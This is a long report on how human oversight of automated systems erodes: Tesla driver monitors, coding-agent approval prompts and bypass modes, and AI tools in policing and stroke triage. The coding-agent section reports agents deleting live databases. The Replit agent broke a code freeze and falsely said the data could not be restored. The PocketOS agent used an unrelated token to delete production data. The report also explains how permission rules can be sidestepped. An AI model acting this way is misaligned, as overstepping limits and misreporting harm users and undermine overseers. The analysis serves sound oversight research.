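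In July 2026, a family on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia filmed a Tesla driver slumped to one side and apparently asleep at about 100 km/h. Two children were asleep in the car. Lambert blames the driver's large sunglasses for the monitor's failure to intervene. That is plausible given what the manual says, but a video shot from another car can't show which system was on or what its camera detected. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that in November, police in Ottawa stopped a Model Y driver whose eyes were closed and whose hands were off the wheel, and issued a C$490 fine.

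These cases are good evidence that people sleep in moving Teslas and that the monitor doesn't always stop them. They are almost useless for estimating how often this happens, because 17 videos are consistent with very different rates. According to Shepardson, one NHTSA investigation covers 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. If the drivers of one in 10,000 of these cars slept at the wheel in 2026, there would be 320 such drivers, and about one in 19 would have ended up online. If the drivers of one in 100 did, there would be 32,000, and about one in 1,900 would have ended up online.

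The people who appear in videos are also unusual. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of owners sleeping, gaming and watching television as a genre. An owner who films a nap for an audience may be staging it, and a driver who sleeps alone on the way home from a night shift will probably never appear in a video unless a stranger notices. The 17 videos from 2026 could reflect more sleeping, more cars with the software or a fashion for posting such videos.

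A driver is cited only if an officer sees them, stops the car and records the reason, so thirteen citations in a state as large as California probably reflect how rarely this happens more than how many drivers sleep. Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA what Tesla had told it about the frequency of such behaviour. Tesla's records would be much better evidence than anything on social media, although a driver who deceived the monitor would look attentive in those records too.

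### How monitors perform in tests

AAA compared camera and steering-wheel monitoring in four cars. The Cadillac Escalade and Subaru Forester used infrared cameras, while the Hyundai Santa Fe and Tesla Model 3 used only the steering wheel. Four researchers drove each car on a California toll road by day and by night, in ten-minute segments. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic, and a second car drove ahead to shield the test car from other vehicles.

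The researchers first imitated ordinary inattention by taking their hands off the wheel and looking down, with their heads either facing the road or turned toward the centre console. After each warning, they paid attention for about five seconds and then looked down again. In a later segment, they used no devices and tried to avoid warnings for as long as possible by moving the wheel, their heads and their eyes.

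| Average time between warnings | Steering-wheel monitoring | Camera monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inattention | About 57 seconds | About 7 seconds |
| Deliberate evasion | 339 seconds | 135 seconds |
| Increase | About 6 times | About 19 times |

The cars with cameras did better in both conditions, but their performance dropped far more when drivers deliberately evaded monitoring. A manufacturer that tested a monitor only on ordinary distraction would greatly overestimate how well it works against a driver trying to defeat it. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels more than two miles in 135 seconds. Drivers evading the camera still had to glance at the road from time to time, while the steering-wheel systems would have let them ignore it for about six miles.

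AAA also found that in tests of ordinary inattention, drivers of the camera cars were engaged for about five times as much of the time as drivers of the other cars. This follows largely from the test's rule that each warning was followed by five seconds of attention, so it is not an estimate of how attentive real drivers are. The sample was also small, with four researchers in four cars. Three of the four cars went longer between warnings at night. AAA attributes this to the researchers getting better at evasion, which owners have months to practise.

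IIHS, the insurers' research organisation, has tested more systems than AAA and, unlike AAA, checked what happens when the monitor's view is blocked. Its engineers covered the camera, obscured the driver's face, and had the driver look down and take their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also had the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) states that a system should not start in any of these conditions and should give a warning if it is already running.

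None of the 14 systems met all these requirements. Ford's two systems came closest. They gave a warning as soon as the engineers covered the camera or the driver's face, but they didn't detect that the driver's hands were full. BMW's system didn't react to a covered camera or face. The Mercedes-Benz had no monitoring camera.

The overall ratings also cover what a car does after it detects inattention, how much it involves the driver and whether the system can run with other safety features switched off. Lexus Teammate was rated "acceptable", two systems were "marginal" and 11 were "poor". For driver monitoring alone, both Ford systems were acceptable, four systems were marginal and eight were poor, including both of Tesla's.

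These results are now old. IIHS lists only these 14 systems on its ratings page, and it announced no new safeguard ratings from May to October 2026. It tested Tesla software released before the December 2023 recall, in which Tesla changed its driver monitoring. A buyer therefore can't use the ratings to judge how well a new Tesla detects a sleeping driver.

### What crash investigators have found

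Ford's BlueCruise had one of the two best monitoring scores and the top score for attention reminders. It was also in use during both crashes that the NTSB investigated. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 miles per hour at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered beforehand. Three people in the stationary vehicles died.

In the first crash, in San Antonio in February 2024, the driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's central screen and rarely at the road. In the second, in Philadelphia eight days later, the driver was impaired, speeding in a work zone and probably using a phone. IIHS had tested how the car responds when a driver looks away continuously, but the San Antonio driver's brief glances at the road reset the timer. A system can therefore pass a sensible test and still fail to detect a common form of distraction.

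Attention wouldn't necessarily have prevented both crashes. In each case, the driver of the car ahead did react, swerving around the stationary vehicle just before the crash, but in Philadelphia that driver then lost control and hit a barrier.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers a much larger set of 956 crashes, from 2018 to August 2023, in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 109 cases, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these and at least ten seconds in 19.

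Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of the 135 crashes for which investigators could determine the driver's response. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, although they had met Tesla's monitoring requirements at the time, so those requirements were evidently too easy to meet. NHTSA's review can't show how often drivers are inattentive, because it covers only crashes and leaves out the times when drivers reacted soon enough to avoid one.

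Some drivers didn't notice that the car had stopped steering. In another 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have turned the steering wheel enough to switch off automatic steering while the cruise control kept running. Investigators analysed 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. NHTSA attributes these crashes mainly to the combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design.

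There is much less evidence on defeat devices. NTSB attributes the two crashes it investigated to distraction, impairment and overreliance on automation, and NHTSA doesn't count defeat devices as a separate category. A working device makes the car record the driver as attentive, and its owner may remove it before the police arrive. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives data from crashes that set off airbags or similar equipment, but airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Police reports are also incomplete. IIHS reported in August 2026 that they usually omit drivers' phone use.

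The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that defeat devices rarely play a part in crashes. It would be just as wrong to assume that every driver who fell asleep had used one. In October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones on a California motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver told police that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. He may have deceived the monitor or slept through its warnings, or the monitor may never have detected that he was asleep. We can't tell which from his statement, and a driver in his position has a reason to emphasise the car's part in the crash.

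### Improvised robotaxis

Some ride-hail drivers use their cars as improvised robotaxis, letting a Level 2 system do most of the driving while they carry passengers. In October 2024, Reuters published interviews with 11 ride-hail drivers who used Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Some said it made the work less stressful and let them drive longer. Reuters also described a crash near Las Vegas that April, in which a Tesla running the software and carrying an Uber passenger hit an SUV.

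A ride-hail driver who watches the road throughout is supervising the system as its design requires, but the job makes this harder. If a system makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, someone who commutes for 250 hours a year will face about one every four years, while someone who drives passengers for 2,000 hours a year will face about two every year. The ride-hail driver also has to stay alert through long, uneventful shifts. A driver who works extra hours because the software makes them less tiring may be supervising it when most tired.

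The passenger in the back seat may not be able to tell whether the driver is watching the road, and may overestimate the car's safety because robotaxis have a good record. In July 2026, IIHS reported that driverless cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, had crash rates 68% lower than human drivers. Waymo designed those cars to operate without a supervisor, so the figure doesn't apply to a Level 2 car whose driver has stopped watching.

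Eleven interviews can't show how many ride-hail drivers work this way or how closely they supervise. Ride-hail companies know when a driver has a passenger, and the carmaker may know when the assistance system is on. Counting improvised robotaxis would require both sets of records.

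## Coding agents: how approval prompts work and how users switch them off

Users of coding agents can often stop supervising them by changing a setting, whereas a driver who wants to stop supervising a car usually has to fool a sensor. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists such a setting for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Cursor. "YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is programmers' nickname for running an agent without supervision.

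### Where the prompt sits

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that can open files and run commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". If a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, the model proposes an action, such as opening the test file. The program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes the next action. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or a question, or when the user interrupts.

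The approval prompt appears after the model proposes an action and before the program carries it out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt shows the command with a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The user can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or refuse.

A user answering an approval prompt is in a much easier position than a driver supervising a Level 2 car. The car keeps moving while the driver works out what is wrong, but the agent waits for as long as the user needs, and refusing the command prevents the harm completely. However, the user sees only the command and has to work out what it will do.

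Approval prompts come from the program, such as Claude Code, rather than from the model it uses. In its documentation, Anthropic explains that written instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what Claude Code allows. For example, telling an agent never to delete anything makes a deletion less likely but doesn't block it.

Users can also set rules that forbid an action, require a prompt for it, or allow it without one. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow permission can't create an exception to a broad ban. Harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, run without a prompt even if no rule allows them.

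### How users remove it

A user who chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command (a line of text that tells the computer to run a program) creates a rule that lets the agent run that command without asking in every later session in the same project. Teams can also share their rules, so a programmer may never see a prompt that a colleague turned off.

Bypass mode turns off nearly all the prompts at once. Claude Code still stops a few actions in this mode, including some commands that would delete the whole disk or the user's home folder, although users can turn off the prompt for those too. Anthropic says the mode disables both permission prompts and safety checks, and advises people to use it only in an isolated environment, such as a container, which separates the agent from the rest of the computer.

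Other users leave the prompts on but walk away. A prompt that appears at 3 a.m. holds up the work until morning. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published in March 2026, acknowledges that the default prompts made it impossible to start a large task and leave. One customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and the customer found three sets of proposed changes that morning.

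Claude Code and Cursor handle unattended work differently. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it starts in a mode that refuses any action that would normally need a prompt, unless the user has arranged approval in advance. The user then has to predict which commands the job will need, and the easiest way to avoid missing one is to allow far too many. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also offers cloud agents that never ask for approval. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that these agents work on dedicated machines, which keeps them away from the user's computer.

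Some people apparently install third-party software to accept prompts for them, but the evidence is limited. In *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool lists an "auto-accept" extension and complains that confirmations still appear.

### How one rule can allow everything

An allow rule is a pattern that Claude Code compares with the text of a command. The pattern can match one exact command or contain a wildcard that stands for any text. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows any Python program, including one that deletes folders, reads stored passwords, sends files to another computer or starts other programs.

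Suppose a user has allowed all Python commands but not the usual command for deleting a folder. The user gets a prompt if the model proposes the usual command, but a short Python program that deletes the same folder runs immediately. A model could do this without malice, because writing a small script is a normal way to tidy up many files.

| Allow rule | What the user probably wants | What else it allows |
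|---|---|---|
| One exact test command | Run the project's tests | Whatever someone has written into the tests |
| Any "git log" command | Read the project's history | Very little |
| Any git command | Save and compare versions | Discarding unsaved work, or starting another program |
| Any Python command | Run the project's scripts | Almost anything the user could do on the computer |

Even the first rule is only as safe as the tests, because an agent that can edit files without approval can change the tests and then run them.

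Rules that forbid commands have a similar weakness because they also match text. A ban on the usual deletion command doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same files. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a firm limit to use a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, regardless of how the command is written.

Broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created an allow rule for shell commands by June. It puts rules that allow every shell command at 5%, and rules such as "any Python command", which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, at another 43%. If these are percentages of all active users, almost half had in effect given the agent full permission. If they are percentages of only those with a rule, about a quarter had.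 It isn't clear which is meant.

Many users who have removed supervision may not have realised it. Someone with a rule that automatically approves a broad range of Python commands still gets prompts for other commands, and so thinks they are supervising the agent, while the commands that could do the most damage run without a prompt.

### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor compared

During 2026, Claude Code and Cursor both stopped relying on users to review most actions. Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may run. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August, and by late November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" setting for new users on 22 May and introduced a similar classifier as the recommended default a week later.

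OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a default in which the agent could work freely inside the project folder but had to ask the user before changing files elsewhere or using the network.

| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, May 2026 | Cursor, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual or recommended setting | Classifier reviews riskier actions | Sandbox, with user approval to go outside it | Sandbox where possible, classifier for most other actions |
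| Setting with more user approvals | Manual mode | Approval for commands outside a trusted set | Allowlist mode with an empty list |
| Setting without routine prompts | Bypass mode | Full access | Run Everything |
| Limits left in that setting | Bans set by the user and a few built-in checks | No sandbox or approvals | Optional protections, such as one against deleting files |

Codex users can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. The agent then has to work within the sandbox's limits because it can't ask to go beyond them. No one supervises the agent, but the sandbox prevents much of the harm that a supervisor might have stopped. The agent can still ruin files in the project folder, but the default sandbox makes the project's saved history read-only, so the user can usually restore anything already saved there. Bypass mode on a programmer's ordinary computer offers no such protection,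 though users of either setup would truthfully report that they had turned off approval prompts.

Codex also has an optional automatic reviewer for requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI reports that sessions with the reviewer on stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

Users sometimes make these changes unknowingly. In *Run mode not respected*, Cursor user Paul_Boudreaux complained that a checkbox on an approval prompt had changed the run mode for all his work. The box was labelled "Enable Auto-review" and already ticked, so approving a single command also handed later decisions to the classifier. Cursor replied that the box was an intentional nudge but accepted that ticking it in advance didn't make the user's consent clear enough.

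### Do experienced users supervise less?

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the best available evidence on how supervision changes with experience. It measured how often Claude Code users let the agent work without approving any action by hand. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

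Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently rather than less. A beginner who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user may let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who follows the whole job may understand it better than someone who approves 40 commands one by one. Watching is also often practical, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

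But the changes in the two averages could come from different people or different sessions. Suppose experienced users run 40% of their sessions on full auto-approval and never look at them. If they interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%, and all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 9%. The study's figures are therefore consistent with users watching their auto-approved sessions carefully or ignoring them completely.

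Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or make a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action. The study's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced users, who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February, must have averaged about five a day. Some of the difference between them and beginners may reflect the kind of people who use the product that much.

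Other figures in the study fit less well with the idea that users watch constantly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited suggest that few people could watch closely for that long. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct or because they watched less.

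Approving and interrupting also catch different errors. An approval prompt can stop a destructive command before it starts. A user who relies on interrupting can stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but probably not one that deletes a database in a few seconds. The study measured how often users stepped in, not what share of dangerous errors they caught, so it can't show whether the newer style of supervision is as safe as the older one.

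The agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic considers these questions an important form of oversight, but auto mode now encourages the model to continue without asking them.

The study also found that, in agents other companies had built on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic has a limited view of its customers' systems and may miss a later review, although its classification more often erred the other way, finding human involvement where there was none. The pattern is still worrying because mistakes on a complex task are probably harder to spot afterwards.

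### What a 97% approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but accepts that most of the commands were probably safe.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users review commands carefully. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.99% of all commands, and a careless user who approves everything will approve 100%. The two would look almost identical in Anthropic's data.

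Plans are a more useful comparison. Claude Code can propose a plan before it changes anything, and users rejected 39% of these. Many users evidently do read what the agent proposes when it is a readable summary of the whole job. But users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, and one of the options on the screen is to keep planning. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects the kind of question as well as how much attention users gave it. Reviewing a plan also can't catch errors that the agent introduces while carrying it out.

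In an experiment that gives more direct evidence of inattention, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their approval prompts.

Anthropic also reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% includes people who silenced a single prompt for a harmless test command as well as people who turned off every prompt, so it doesn't mean that most users had given up supervision.

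The 25% figure is more worrying, but some of those sessions presumably ran in containers, as Anthropic recommends. It also cannot be compared with the 20% to 40% in the February study, which measured full auto-approval at different levels of experience. Both August figures come from an article explaining why auto mode should replace manual prompts, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasise how poorly the prompts worked. Both figures also describe users' habits before the default changed.

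### When agents have deleted data

Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* covers cases from June 2025 to July 2026. Adversa AI has an interest in the subject because it sells security software for agents. It estimates that users turning off the safeguards explains perhaps half of the cases, but the safeguards were clearly off in only two of the cases it lists. The list covers only publicised incidents, so it can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts. For that, we would need to know how many sessions ran with and without prompts, and how many of each ended in a loss.

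In one of the two clear cases, a Cursor user had turned on the mode that runs commands without approval. In June 2025, he asked the agent to move a project from one web framework to another. The agent tried to delete some old files, failed, and then deleted everything on his computer, including Cursor. He recovered part of his work from Google Drive and GitHub. An approval prompt might have alerted him that the deletion extended beyond the project. Cursor also had optional protections, off by default, against deleting files and changing files outside the project, and other users thought these would probably have prevented the loss.

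Mike Wolak had approval prompts on when he lost his files in October 2025. He was using Claude Code on a Linux system inside Windows. The agent ran a command that started at the system's top folder and deleted every file his account could delete. According to Adversa AI, Wolak approved the command, but the permission system had not detected how destructively it would expand. He recovered nothing. A container would have limited the damage to whatever was inside it, and a backup on another machine would have saved his work.

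A dangerous command may look harmless to the person approving it because of expansion, in which the shell replaces certain symbols with longer text before running the command. In another of the cases, from December 2025, the agent was trying to delete three folders, but its command ended with a tilde and a slash, which stand for the user's home folder, so it also deleted his documents, family photos and stored passwords. Adversa AI doesn't state whether he had prompts on. If he did, the only warning he saw was those two characters at the end of an otherwise reasonable command.

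Harm despite manual approval also occurs outside the famous cases. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. A model graded the severity. The figure doesn't apply to all sessions, because flagged ones are presumably worse than average.

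The Replit case of July 2025 involved another kind of check, an instruction to the agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

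Lemkin hadn't removed this check, but it was only an instruction, and the software didn't enforce it. When he asked about recovery, the agent said the database couldn't be restored. He tried anyway, and the restore worked. A user who had relied on the agent's report might have given up on the data. Replit soon introduced separate databases for development and live use, which would have kept an agent working on the development copy away from the real records.

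The PocketOS case is the best documented, because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its founder was using Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

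The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. A single request deleted the live database and its attached backups in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping to reconstruct the rest from payments, calendars and emails.

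Crane doesn't say which approval mode he was using, so we can't tell whether he had removed the prompt. Around that time, according to a reply in *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, users could set Cursor to ask before every command, run commands automatically in a sandbox, or run everything. A prompt would have shown that the command deleted a volume, which should have been enough to stop an attentive programmer. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and didn't indicate that it held live data.

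As in the Replit case, the agent broke written rules against destructive actions. Crane quotes a "confession" in which the agent states that it guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model generated the explanation afterwards, in answer to his question. But Anthropic's March post had already described similar behaviour, in which an agent ran into a login error and began searching for other tokens without asking.

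Crane writes that Railway gave every token full permissions that couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. On either account, a token limited to managing web addresses would have prevented the deletion, regardless of Crane's approval settings.

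Railway eventually recovered all the data. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but requests sent directly by software, like the agent's, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests, so users have time to reverse a deletion even if they approved it without reading or were asleep when it happened.

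## Professional tools: when human review becomes a formality

A programmer who turns off approval prompts often makes that decision alone. In a police department or a hospital, one person buys the AI system, another sets the rules for using it, and a third signs the result. Any of them can remove human supervision, and the person who signs may have had little say in that decision.

When organisations remove human supervision, they mostly do it by naming a reviewer who doesn't really review, or by using a tool for a task other than the one its developer assessed it for. Neither leaves an obvious trace, such as a weight on a steering wheel.

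### One careless person or a whole organisation

An officer who signs one report unread after a double shift has been careless. If most officers in the department sign reports unread because they have too many to finish, the department has in effect chosen to do without review, even if its written policy requires it. One way to tell the difference is to imagine a careful colleague in the employee's place, with the same workload, training and instructions. If the colleague would probably skip the review too, the organisation removed the supervision.

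Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), similarly argues that vendors and managers promise speed from AI, tell workers to check everything, and blame them when an error gets through. He compares these workers to American B-17 pilots in the Second World War, recounting how more than 400 of the bombers crash-landed in nearly identical ways because tired pilots confused the landing gear lever with an identical one for the wing flaps. The crashes almost stopped once the levers had different shapes.

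The comparison has a limit, as Stanley partly concedes. An officer who signs a report without reading it does so knowingly, unlike a pilot who pulls the wrong lever. Bad design can explain why so many people skip a check, but it doesn't necessarily excuse each of them.

### Facial recognition as grounds for arrest

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. The suspect may not be in the database. Companies that sell the software insist that police use a match only as a lead, according to Criminal Legal News. The detective is supposed to supervise the system by looking for other evidence that the person committed the crime.

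A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025, excerpted in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, drew on documents from 23 police departments. Its main finding, according to Fortune (2025), was that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition without other evidence, and in most cases hadn't gathered basic information such as alibis. The Post relied on the records it could get, so this isn't a national rate. But a few careless detectives are unlikely to explain the same practice in 15 departments.

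One of the people arrested was Christopher Gatlin, a father of four with no apparent ties to the crime scene. A transit police detective had run a poor-quality image through the software. Gatlin couldn't pay the $75,000 bond, so he went to jail. It took him more than two years to clear his name.

Some officers checked the match poorly. The Post's reporting, quoted in Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases*, describes officers who relied on their own judgment that the faces matched, or who showed the suspect's photo to witnesses. Because the software picks people who look like the culprit, a witness who sees a resemblance adds little evidence.

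A witness identification can add little to the evidence from a match, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a match leaves a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick out the right person 80% of the time but a close lookalike 60% of the time. If the witness picks out the suspect, the chance of guilt rises only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If the police instead find the suspect's phone near the scene, which would be true of 80% of guilty suspects and 2% of innocent ones, the chance rises to 98%.

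Police can also ignore independent evidence. In 2019, officers in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after a facial recognition match, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

A judge who issues an arrest warrant can act as a second reviewer only if the police explain how they identified the suspect. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who leave out the facial recognition search are hiding the unreliable step in the investigation.

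By January 2025, the Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen by June 2026. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't have to disclose that they used the software. The increase may partly reflect more people finding out it was used and suing.

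Several lawsuits in 2026 concern earlier arrests. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest, without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

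A Kentucky case shows why a written policy doesn't settle who removed human supervision. A detective in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that police can't arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the department's policy allowed face recognition matches only as leads.

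If that is right, the detective broke a rule. But a rule that a department never teaches or enforces has little effect on what detectives do. Burt (2026) explains in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the department's liability in a similar suit against police in Reno, Nevada, depends on training.

### Stroke triage used as diagnosis

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. Fast treatment can limit the damage, so some hospitals use software that checks brain scans for signs of a blockage and alerts doctors to the most urgent cases. Suppliers include Viz.ai and RapidAI, according to Fierce Biotech. The software changes which scan a specialist reads first, but the specialist is still supposed to read every scan.

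In April 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to healthcare providers because reports from practice suggested that some didn't know the limits of software that flags suspected blockages in large brain arteries. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) tells them never to use the software as a replacement for a specialist's reading. A scan without an alert may still show a blockage. The agency warned that misuse could lead to missed diagnoses, injury or death, but it didn't say how many patients had been harmed, so the letter is better evidence of the misunderstanding than of its consequences.

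The same software can be safe for triage and dangerous for diagnosis. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a blockage. The software flags 90 of those 100, and specialists detect 95% of the blockages in the scans they read. If the software is used for triage and specialists still read every scan, they miss about five blockages. If doctors treat scans without an alert as clear, they miss the ten that the software didn't flag and another four or five among those it did, roughly triple the number.

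Even more blockages are missed if the software doesn't cover every artery, which the FDA also warned about. If 30 of the 100 blockages are in arteries the software wasn't designed to check, and it flags 90% of the other 70, it misses 37. Doctors who rely on it for diagnosis would miss about that many, instead of five. The developer's 90% figure would still be correct for the arteries it tested.

In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the radiologist Vivek Bansal said that doctors' over-reliance on this software may come from a team trying to do the right thing for a patient under severe time pressure.

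Using triage software for diagnosis doesn't necessarily break a rule. BioWorld points out that US clinicians are free to use medical products outside their labelled use. But they can't rely on the evidence for triage to show that the software is safe for diagnosis.

People who don't know that a specialist has to read every scan haven't deliberately removed supervision. Not knowing became a weaker excuse after the FDA's letter. In July 2023, the FDA added a study of how the software performs in practice and left its recommendations unchanged. A hospital that knew of these warnings and still let staff treat scans as clear when the software raised no alert would have removed supervision deliberately.

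### Police reports drafted by AI

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that uses a language model to draft police reports from body-camera audio. A draft can be ready about five minutes after the recording ends. Axon's product sheet, *Draft One*, states that officers must review each report, fill in the blanks and sign off on its accuracy.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the checks. The program inserts placeholders where information is missing, and officers can't submit a report until they have dealt with them. Officers also have to type their name under a statement that they reviewed the report. Departments can turn on two more checks. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. The other requires or recommends that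 officers change at least 10% to 40% of the words.

Voice Media Group's *RoboCop on Patrol* reports that police in Arvada and Westminster, Colorado, disabled the absurd sentences, while departments in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used them. An administrator makes this choice for every officer, so it is clearly the organisation's decision. It isn't misuse, because Axon made this check optional. Disabling it doesn't prove that officers in Arvada stopped reading their reports.

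The optional checks are weaker than they seem. When an Arvada officer demonstrated the program, the draft turned the surname "Martines" into "Martinez" and a vape pen into a "bank pen". He caught both errors, with a reporter present. An officer who skimmed the page would notice the squirrels but could easily miss the surname. The minimum-change rule measures how much of the draft an officer edits, which doesn't show that the officer checked it. At the 10% setting, an officer has to change 40 words of a 400-word draft, and text that replaces placeholders counts toward the total.

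Absurd mistakes occur without anyone planting them. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that a body camera in Heber City, Utah, picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the resulting draft suggested that an officer had become a frog. Errors that look ordinary would be more worrying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asks whether the software might turn a suspect's "yeah", meant only to show that they were listening, into a confession.

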